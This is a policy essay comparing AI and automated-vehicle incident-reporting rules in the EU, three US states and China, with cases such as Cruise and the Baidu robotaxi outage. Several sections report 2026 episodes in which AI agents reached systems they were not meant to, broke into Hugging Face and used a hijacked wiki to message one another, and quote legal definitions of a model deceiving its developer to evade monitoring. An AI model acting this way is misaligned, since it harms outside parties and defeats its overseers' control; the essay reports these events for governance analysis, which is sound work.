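| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | By when | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |
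| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Providers that sign it | Serious incidents | As above | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (delayed to December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No duty to publish |
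| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | No; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | No; anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
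| Illinois, SB 315 (mostly from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | No; anonymised annual summary by 2029 |
| US road-safety regulator's crash order (June 2025 version) | Makers and operators of automated vehicles and advanced driver assistance | Crashes | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser crashes of self-driving vehicles | Yes, with redactions |

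The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as those firms use in hiring and lending, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. In the three American states, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties, including the quarterly risk summaries, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

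The states' laws have few of the advantages that make reporting duties attractive. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute, California's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law does not require usage figures for the model, so officials can't calculate an incident rate. NHTSA's order does not require mileage figures either, and it covers crashes but not near misses.

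### How the breakouts escaped the definitions

In 2026 AI companies and outside researchers disclosed a series of breakouts, in which AI agents acted on outside systems that their developers or testers did not mean them to reach. OpenAI's agents, for instance, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the end of November, none of these events had clearly met the American states' definition of a critical safety incident, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. All three states use essentially the same definition, and an event has to fit one of four descriptions:

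- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

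A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

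The legislators therefore had autonomous hacking in mind, but on a far larger scale than the breakouts. Agents that break into another company's computers are out of control in the ordinary sense, but these agents did not injure anyone. The description of deception doesn't require an injury, and it comes closest to covering a near miss. Even so, a company could argue that its agents attacked outsiders and did not deceive their developer, or that nothing they did made a catastrophe materially more likely.

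Under these definitions, whether a company must report can depend on luck. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers for an hour. If a patient is hurt as a result, the developer has 15 days to inform California. If no one is hurt because the nurses manage with paper records, the developer probably has no duty to report, although its agent did the same thing. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has called its failure to cover the OpenAI hack a mistake, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

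Federal law requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). All 50 states also require companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed. But most of the breakouts that companies have disclosed did not expose personal data, and a company that finds alarming behaviour in its own tests may have no clear obligation to tell the public.

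The European definition is wider but still imperfect. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission says the definition includes cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Article 55 also applies only after a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model it had never released.

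OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office anyway. The AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI also filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over and used to pass messages to one another. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Reuters that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. The Commission would not say when OpenAI had filed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so the public can't judge whether OpenAI filed "without undue delay".

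The AI Office can do more about an inadequate answer than a journalist can. According to The Next Web, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, including for supplying incomplete information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

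The power to fine a company for a poor report doesn't help with failures that the company hasn't noticed. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered what had happened to the German wiki. The deadlines in all these laws depend on what the company knows. California's 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours begin at the latest when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company that monitors its agents carefully will have more to report than one that doesn't, which is another reason to be more lenient with companies that report their own failures.

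### Cruise: a report on time with the worst part missing

A company can also meet its reporting deadline but leave out the most important facts. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran her over and stopped. Its software then misread the collision and steered the car towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

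The version of NHTSA's order then in force required Cruise to report the crash within a day and update its report within ten days. Cruise filed both on time but did not mention the dragging in either, although staff had known about it since the morning after the crash. Cruise also played video of the crash to officials at several agencies, but nobody from the company pointed out the dragging. A law firm it later hired to investigate found that Cruise had meant to rely on the video instead of explaining what it showed, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly.

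California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another government agency and, on 24 October, suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in the state. Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. That year it also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

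The press also missed the dragging at first. Cruise had shown reporters footage that ended before it, and early coverage focused on the human driver who had caused the first collision. Officials corrected the story because they compared what Cruise had told different agencies and could demand the full video. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than $2 million in fines.

California has much weaker powers under SB 53. The law's section on incident reports requires the Office of Emergency Services to review them but does not let it demand a developer's logs. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If so, the law will need the press to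 make it work, even though supporters hoped it would do what the press can't.

Illinois tries to solve this with auditors. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent firm every year and publish a summary of its findings and a redacted copy of its report. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, calls the requirement a first for an American state AI law. But under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The auditor might still notice an unreported incident, since a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

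### What companies tell their investors

Publicly traded American companies already have to disclose serious risks and losses to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and face legal liability if they mislead investors. Two studies from late 2026 compared companies' SEC filings with public records of AI incidents. One looked for mentions of 307 incidents, while the other covered 1,901 incidents and looked mostly for warnings about the same type of risk.

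In the smaller study, Chincholikar and Chawla took the 1,389 entries in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026, identified the organisations that had developed or deployed each system, and kept the 307 incidents they could match with confidence to one of 21 US-listed companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three-quarters of these incidents. The researchers then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident.

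Only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) appeared in the filings as identifiable events, and another three appeared through a lawsuit or other formal legal consequence. For 278, the company mentioned the same broad kind of technology or harm without identifying the incident, and its wording matched both in only 84 of these cases. The researchers found nothing related for the remaining 22. They also read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents that had seemed to be missing, and found none that their search had overlooked.

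The few incidents that companies disclosed had mostly cost them money or led to formal proceedings. General Motors, for example, recorded a charge of about $478 million connected with Cruise. Companies made substantive disclosures about two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 least severe, but with so few cases the study was unlikely to detect a difference in disclosure rates.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) asked whether companies had warned investors about each type of AI risk. They combined the three public collections of AI incidents, which gave 9,001 unique incidents since 2016, and gathered 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples of the results. For 1,901 of these incidents, a company involved had published filings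 both before and after.

An incident in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die counts as covered, because Alphabet warned of that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80% count as missed, since neither filing had a matching warning.

On this generous test, companies had covered 845 incidents (44.5%) and missed 950 (50%). In most of the others, the warning appeared only after the incident. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The share they missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so general warnings have become much more common, but accounts of actual events have not. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%),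 close to the figure in the smaller study.

These findings don't show that companies broke the law. Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad chatbot answer hardly affects Alphabet's value. Both studies leave out private companies and start from databases that rely heavily on news coverage, so they can't measure failures that remained secret. They do show that a disclosure duty written for investors produces very little information about harm to anyone else, even when the press has already reported that harm. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI-specific risks to these filings, on the model of the SEC's rule for cyberattacks. That would help investors, but incidents could still go unreported if companies had to disclose only those important to investors.

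### Wider duties and their cost

Supporters of reporting duties can reply that most of these are drafting faults that legislators can fix. A version of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate had a wider definition of a "safety incident". It covered incidents, such as a frontier model autonomously behaving in ways no user had requested, that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that breaks out of a test and hacks another company fits that definition fairly well, even if no one is injured. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition instead.

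The events of 2026 have increased support for wider reporting duties. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One federal bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Bloomberg Government reports that the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wants a national incident database through which companies could alert the government to emerging threats.

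SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, the part of the law that failed in 2026. New York and Illinois allow a broader review. Officials in both states will recommend changes to the law in their annual reports, and New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements.

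A much wider definition could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Suppose a company runs 10 million agent tasks a day, and in one of every 100,000 the agent does something nobody asked for. Reporting each case would produce 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year, most of them about things like a misplaced file. Aviation and road safety avoid this by sorting events by seriousness. Operators must tell the NTSB about an accident immediately, while NHTSA accepts monthly reports of minor crashes. AI companies could similarly report a breakout within days and send a regular table of lesser failures, along with the number of tasks their agents had performed. Developers would then have to agree on what to count, and a company with better monitoring might look worse until its rivals caught up.

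### Who gets to read the reports

California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public records laws. In California, officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Everyone else gets only the annual summary. In some years the summary may be empty, because there are few frontier developers and the definition of a reportable incident is narrow.

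Some secrecy is reasonable. A report may describe a weakness that engineers haven't yet repaired, and a company that expects its report to appear in a newspaper will have its lawyers remove anything candid. Cruise left the worst fact out of reports to a regulator that publishes crash data. But states that cite aviation to defend confidentiality keep more secret than aviation does. NASA conceals who made a mistake but publishes accounts of what happened, so a pilot at another airline can learn from them. The state AI laws allow officials to publish only combined, anonymised figures, which may not help another developer recognise the same fault in its own system.

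Secrecy also removes pressure from the regulator, because voters can't object to inaction they don't know about. A company can decide that an event was not "critical", much as Bengal's government never declared a famine. If the company does report the event, an overworked or timid agency can file the report and do nothing.

Publicity can improve safety even when officials already have the facts. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The regulator was already publishing those records on its website, so the change mostly made investors more aware of them. NHTSA posts its crash data for anyone to download but lets companies request redactions of confidential business information. A state could similarly publish each AI incident and withhold technical details until the company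 had fixed the fault.

California can publish its first annual summary from January 2027. The summary will leave out the breakouts that prompted OpenAI to ask for a stronger law, unless officials read the definition more broadly than most observers do.

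## The case that a censoring state can still learn of failures, and its record

The American state laws keep incident reports secret on the assumption that officials can fix a problem without the public knowing. China is the most important test of that assumption, because it has a large AI industry and some of the world's strictest censorship. Its leaders still have good reason to want to know when a chemical plant, a railway or a fleet of driverless taxis fails. People who think a state can do without a free press expect such leaders to find ways to get bad news themselves while controlling what everyone else hears.

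### Why a ruler might allow some bad news

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009), in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, describe a dictator's trade-off over press freedom. No dictator can personally watch every local official, and officials who know this may steal or neglect their work. Newspapers help the dictator see which officials to dismiss, but they also show citizens how bad things are, which makes a revolt more likely. A dictator with plenty of oil has more reason to silence the press, because the money comes in even if officials are incompetent, and losing power would mean losing the oil too. A dictator who depends on taxing a productive economy has more need for competent officials, and so for newspapers. The data are consistent with this, since oil-rich countries have less free media, especially if they aren't democracies.

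A ruler can also allow a partly free press. In *China's Strategic Censorship*, Lorentzen (2014) argues that an authoritarian government can benefit from watchdog reporting (journalism that investigates and exposes failure or misconduct by those in power) as long as the reporting targets low-level officials and the government can limit how much is published.

In his model, each district has an official who may be honest or corrupt, and corruption makes the district more likely to do badly. So do national conditions that nobody can observe directly, such as the quality of the government's policies. Journalists report on districts that are doing badly until the number of reports reaches a cap, and then the censors stop them. If *d* is the share of districts doing badly and *c* is the cap, the share that appears in the news is

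min(*d*, *c*)

When the number of reports is below the cap, readers know exactly how many districts are in trouble, but once it reaches the cap, they know only that the true number is at least that high. This uncertainty protects the ruler, because a revolt succeeds only if many districts join, and people in each unhappy district have to guess how many other districts are unhappy.

Some invented numbers show how much reporting a ruler can afford. Suppose that every value of *d* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that a revolt's chance of success equals the share of districts that join. Success is worth 1 to each of them, failure is worth nothing, and an unhappy district that stays quiet gets 0.7. With no censorship, unhappy districts revolt whenever they read that more than 70% of districts are in trouble. Now suppose the ruler caps the reports at a quarter of all districts. When the reports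 reach the cap, an unhappy district puts the chance of a successful revolt at

[(1 − 0.25³) / 3] / [(1 − 0.25²) / 2] = 0.7

This is the average value of *d* above the cap, with more weight on high values because a district in trouble is more likely to be in a country where many other districts are too. It is just low enough to keep the district quiet, and a higher cap would risk a revolt.

The table shows what the ruler learns from the press under this cap, in a country of 1,000 districts.

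| Districts doing badly | Districts in the news | Chance that any one of them appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 250 | 250 | 100% |
| 500 | 250 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

The ruler avoids revolt and, in a good year, still hears about every failure, but in a bad year most failing officials escape exposure. Lorentzen points out that a government that censors reports also loses sight of how much discontent there is. The system therefore works worst when failures are most widespread. By the same logic, a censoring state might readily allow reports about one company's faulty chatbot but not about a weakness that every large company's models share, even though the shared weakness would be more dangerous.

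Chinese journalism in the 1990s and 2000s fitted the model quite well. In 1994 China Central Television (CCTV), the government's most important propaganda outlet, launched *Focus*, a prime-time programme that investigated corruption. In 2000 the newspaper *Southern Weekend* revealed that careless blood collection had infected whole villages in Henan with HIV, often with the collusion of local officials. The party's propaganda department often let reporters pursue such a story for a while, then ordered them to repeat official press releases. An editor told Lorentzen that the longer reporters worked on an incident, the more likely they were to move from the bare facts to its underlying causes.

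Coverage of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake followed this pattern. State and local newspapers questioned for four days why so many school buildings had collapsed, according to The China Story's *China's Defiant Local Newspapers*. *Southern Weekend* then published allegations of corruption that unsettled more senior officials. The state news agency accused the paper of bias, and critical reports disappeared.

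The state has since become less tolerant of such reporting. According to The China Story, local journalism flourished only briefly, and that period ended after the 2000s. Lowy Institute's *China where not all media are created equal* adds that business publications had somewhat more freedom than others until slower growth and the trade conflict with the United States made economic news more sensitive. Some newspapers still try to publish investigations. Lingua Sinica describes an exposé in *Southern Weekend* (also known as *Southern Weekly*) about a young township official whose drowning local investigators had called an accident. His family later unlocked his phone and found evidence of pressure and corruption in the local government. Censors deleted the article soon after it appeared.

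The internet may have contributed to the decline. An extension of Lorentzen's model shows that a ruler may allow less critical reporting in newspapers when more information spreads through channels the government can't control, such as the internet.

### Learning without newspapers

Reporters at China's state news organisations also write confidential reports for officials, which can include facts their newspapers are not allowed to print. In theory, this informs the government without embarrassing it publicly. But local politicians control the local press and administration, so Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, expect both local news and internal reports to reach Beijing in distorted form.

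They argue that social media helps national leaders get round this problem, because the national government regulates it. They studied 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and found far more sensitive posts than they had expected, including more than 2.5 million about protests. A simple analysis of the posts could predict most protests and strikes in their data a day in advance. It could also predict which politicians would face corruption charges, up to a year before the first legal action.

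A government may use such information to suppress protest. In 2013 people in Chengdu used Weibo to call for a Saturday demonstration against a local chemical project. The city government saw the posts and declared that weekend working days, with compulsory attendance for students. Only a few hundred people demonstrated, while more than 10,000 joined a similar protest in Kunming on the same day. Chengdu's officials learned from the posts what people were angry about, but not whether the project was safe.

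Social media also carries the risk that worries rulers in Lorentzen's model. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) found that social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes between cities from 2009 to 2017, despite strict censorship. A government that wants to read its citizens' complaints has to let them post, and other citizens can read the posts too.

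The state can also order companies to report failures. This may be its greatest advantage in dealing with AI, because AI companies hold the logs needed to explain a failure. A Chinese ministry doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit, a leak or a new law before asking for them, and it can stop an industry from expanding with a single instruction.

A censoring state can learn of AI failures only if the information is true when it reaches the ministry. Some failures also start as scattered complaints that nobody has connected, so it matters which complaints the censors leave online.

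### What the censors deleted

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, studied which posts censors removed. In the first half of 2011, their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could read them, then kept checking which had disappeared. About 13% had. In the three cases the researchers tracked in near real time, including a crash on the Shanghai subway, censors made most of their deletions within a day.

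The researchers identified 87 sudden bursts of discussion and worked out what event had caused each one. They then measured how much harder the censors worked during the burst:

censorship magnitude = % deleted during the burst − % deleted at other times

The share of posts deleted rose by an average of 27 percentage points for events that could bring people together, such as protests. It fell by 1 point for government policies and 4 points for other news. Censors were no more likely to delete scathing criticism of the government and its leaders than praise. In Wenzhou, they even deleted posts supporting an environmental activist whom the central government also supported, probably because he had a record of organising people.

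This partly supports the idea that a censoring state can still learn of failures. A complaint about a policy or a local official had a good chance of staying online, where officials could read it. However, some of the most heavily censored posts concerned harms that a government ought to want to know about. In January 2011, villagers in Jiangsu province gathered at a battery factory to demand answers about children sickened by lead. People posting about it said that hospitals had refused to give patients their lead test results. Censors removed many of these posts, apparently because the victims had organised.

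This is a serious problem for failures like the faulty credit-scoring model, which victims may recognise only by comparing their experiences. If censors become more active as soon as victims start to find one another, they interrupt the comparisons that could reveal a pattern to anyone, including the government.

The study by King and colleagues can't count posts that people were too frightened to write or that websites blocked before they appeared. It describes 2011, and the rules have tightened since. The researchers inferred the censors' purpose from the posts the censors deleted, although people who knew the system later confirmed the researchers' account.

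### Death ceilings

Reports to ministries have a different weakness. In 2004 China began giving each province annual "death ceilings", limits on deaths from various kinds of accident. Officials in a province that exceeded a ceiling would find it harder to get promoted. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the ceilings with the deaths that provinces reported.

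In every category, provinces often reported totals just under the ceiling and rarely just over it. Accurate figures should not show this pattern. If a province's ceiling is 200 deaths and its expected total is also about 200, chance alone will move the total by about 14 either way (the square root of 200), so 203 should be almost as common as 197. Better road policing or mine inspection can lower the expected total, but it can't make the actual total stop at 199. Whoever controls the paperwork can do that, for example by recording a December death in January or classifying it as something other than an accident.

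Fisman and Wang call the pattern suggestive of manipulation because they couldn't observe officials altering records. They also found that reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave safety incentives to city officials. The programme may have saved lives, but it may also have given more people a reason to adjust the figures. Reported deaths alone can't show how much of the fall was real.

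The ceilings repeated, in a milder form, the mistake of the Great Leap Forward, when officials reported the harvests on which their careers depended. Confidential reporting works for American pilots partly because NASA can't punish them, whereas the Chinese programme punished officials for numbers they supplied themselves. An AI regulator that ranked companies by the incidents they admitted would create the same temptation, in a democracy as much as in China. In a country with a free press, though, a reporter could at least compare the official total with hospital records or talk to bereaved families, and an official who expected that would have less to gain from a false total.

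### Chernobyl, Wenzhou and Wuhan

Soviet engineers knew about a fault involved in the Chernobyl explosion before it happened on 26 April 1986. The reactor's control rods were supposed to reduce its power, but their graphite sections could briefly increase it when operators inserted the rods from a fully raised position. Engineers had noticed this in 1983 during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. According to the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the designers told other organisations and plants about the effect and promised changes, but didn't make them, and the operating instructions contained no suitable warning. Staff at other plants learned little about an earlier accident in 1975, when part of the core of a similar reactor near Leningrad overheated and fuel was damaged.

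The operators who pressed the emergency shutdown button at Chernobyl therefore didn't know that it could make things worse. "The state knew" can mean that one design institute knew and the operators in a control room hundreds of kilometres away didn't. A free press or a confidential system like NASA's might have spread the news of the Leningrad accident, but Soviet secrecy prevented both.

On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another in Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged the signalling equipment, and a design flaw made it show green instead of red. Workers soon broke up and buried part of the wreckage, which convinced many people that the railway ministry was hiding evidence. King and colleagues cite Rebecca MacKinnon's finding that officials asked internet companies to "track and censor critical postings" about the crash. Millions of people posted about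 it anyway, and some newspapers kept investigating after the authorities told them to stop.

Within weeks the government had slowed its fastest trains and suspended approvals for new lines. In its final report, in December, it blamed design flaws and bad management and held 54 people responsible. The ministry had the signalling equipment and its records from the first day, so it learned little about the cause from public anger. The anger probably made it harder to close the case by blaming lightning. Without the outcry, a crash that killed 40 people would still have led to some inquiry, but nobody can know how candid it would have been.

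The first weeks of COVID-19 are the most direct test of internal reporting. After local officials concealed an outbreak of SARS in 2003, China built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections straight to Beijing. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with an unexplained pneumonia. Steven Lee Myers of the *New York Times* (2020) reported in *China Created a Fail-Safe System to Track Contagions. It Failed* that hospitals deferred to local health officials, who wanted to avoid sending bad news to Beijing. National health authorities first heard of the outbreak after somebody leaked two internal documents online.

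Police then reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. On 20 January a leading government adviser confirmed publicly that the virus was spreading between people, and three days later the authorities sealed off the city. Beijing had built a direct reporting line, but hospital managers still had to work with the local officials it was meant to bypass. The leak did what the reporting system should have done, which counts against the view that such a system makes leaks and reporters unnecessary. Still, the disease was unknown, and doctors had real reasons for doubt. Many countries with a free press also failed to act on the warning they got in January, so publicity doesn't guarantee a good response either.

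### A crash in Anhui and a hundred stalled taxis

Some of China's most visible AI failures have involved automated cars. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three people. Valiyathara (2025) reported in *China* that the crash raised concerns about automated driving. Within days Xiaomi published a timeline. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over, and seconds later the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h.

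The families' questions had spread widely online by then, and censors did not stop the crash from becoming national news. In April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do and to avoid terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements. It also restricted their use of software updates to test unfinished features on customers. A country without a free press can still have a public scandal and a quick official response.

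A larger failure followed a year later, when driverless taxis operated by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that police began receiving calls from the public at 8:57 p.m. By the next day, the police had publicly blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, and quoted by Reuters.

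Chinese journalists covered the outage promptly and often critically. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) described cars stuck in fast lanes and on elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Wang (2026) suggested in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, published by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, that system-wide failures might prove harder for the industry than isolated accidents. One passenger said in 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Phoenix news site, that the emergency button had repeatedly cut off and that reaching customer service took more than 20 calls. Another passenger got through in about ten seconds and left the car.

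The government also acted quickly, but in private. In April, three national agencies called a meeting with officials from cities that had robotaxis or were testing automated driving, and the government stopped issuing new permits. Anonymous sources described this to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify it, and the ministries did not immediately answer its questions, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze stopped companies from adding cars or expanding to new cities. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that it had ended by late July.

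New rules followed the Wuhan outage. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days after the outage, says the cars stopped where they were because losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform triggered a safety routine. It also describes a draft national standard, completed on 16 June, that would require cars to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance by themselves. On 4 August the government announced the country's first compulsory safety rules for autonomous vehicles, according to Zhang's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the rules take effect in July 2027 and require a way to deactivate the system. The OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), a summary written by software, also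 links the outage to a proposed road safety law that would give manufacturers specific duties.

Officials had probably started work on the technical standard before March, since eleven weeks is a short time to draft one. The record is still strong, because a failure that injured nobody led to a national meeting within weeks and a freeze on the whole industry's growth. In *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*, an article in Fortune's Chinese edition, Gioino (2026) contrasted this with the United States, where a series of robotaxi accidents had produced no new federal rules. The Chinese government also avoided, at least within its own borders, the mistake that kept Chernobyl's operators ignorant, because it brought together officials from many cities.

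But the public never got a proper explanation. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. Baidu's taxis returned to three outlying districts in early August. 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reported that as of September Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed. A lost connection explains why the cars stopped, but not why so many lost their connections at once or why the emergency service couldn't cope.

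The missing explanation also matters outside China. 金融科技日报 reports that Baidu began testing on public roads in Switzerland in June and in London at the end of July, so passengers and officials in both countries have an interest in what went wrong in Wuhan. In December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco stranded many of Waymo's driverless cars, the company published an explanation within days. No law required it to, but Waymo faced reporters and city officials who could keep asking in public.

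The police and the press reported the outage openly, and an official promised to publish findings, but Baidu had still not explained itself five months later. It would be a guess to say that a censor ordered this silence. Baidu may have kept quiet to protect its share price or its technology, as an American company might, and the investigators may have reported privately to the city. Fortune's edition for Chinese readers ran Bloomberg's story about the permit freeze in Chinese, so the subject was not completely forbidden.

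### What companies must report, and to whom

Several reporting duties in Chinese law could apply to AI failures. A 2007 regulation requires the head of a business to report a workplace accident to local authorities within an hour of learning of it. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. By comparison, California gives frontier AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents.

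The 2007 regulation can also lead officials to disclose a good deal. In June 2026 the government of Jiulongpo, a district of Chongqing, completed *九龙坡二郎重庆市内环快速路“2·2”一般道路交通事故调查报告* (2026), its report on a road accident that killed one person that February. The published report covers the direct and indirect causes, how well government bodies did their jobs, who should face penalties, and what a company and two public authorities should change. Nothing suggests that AI was involved in the accident. If officials can publish all this about one death within five months, they could presumably publish as much about 100 stalled taxis.

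One possible reason for the difference is that the regulation covers accidents that injure people or cause direct economic losses. The Wuhan outage may have fallen outside the ordinary procedure because it injured nobody, although on an elevated road at night that was largely luck. China's rule would then have the same flaw as California's.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop its system from producing it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Illegal content includes pornography and incitement to violence, but also material that undermines state power or national unity, so the duty helps the state enforce censorship as well as safety. It is of little use if an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without producing forbidden text, although the cybersecurity rules might cover that.

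State media can expose a company too. Every March CCTV broadcasts a programme for World Consumer Rights Day in which undercover reporters catch businesses mistreating customers. In 2021 it showed that shops, including branches of the bathroom company Kohler and a BMW dealership, were using cameras to record customers' faces without their consent. Kohler had the cameras disconnected, and that July China's highest court issued rules on facial recognition. Few newspapers could get a quicker result. But the government controls CCTV and can choose which companies to leave out, so a company with powerful friends has much less to fear from it than from many competing newsrooms.

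Chinese officials discuss the general dangers of AI quite freely. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warns that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. A government can publish such a warning at little political risk because it doesn't name a company or an official who failed to act, or give victims a reason to gather outside a factory. An account of a particular failure may do all of these things, and such gatherings were what Chinese censors worked hardest to suppress in King and colleagues' data.

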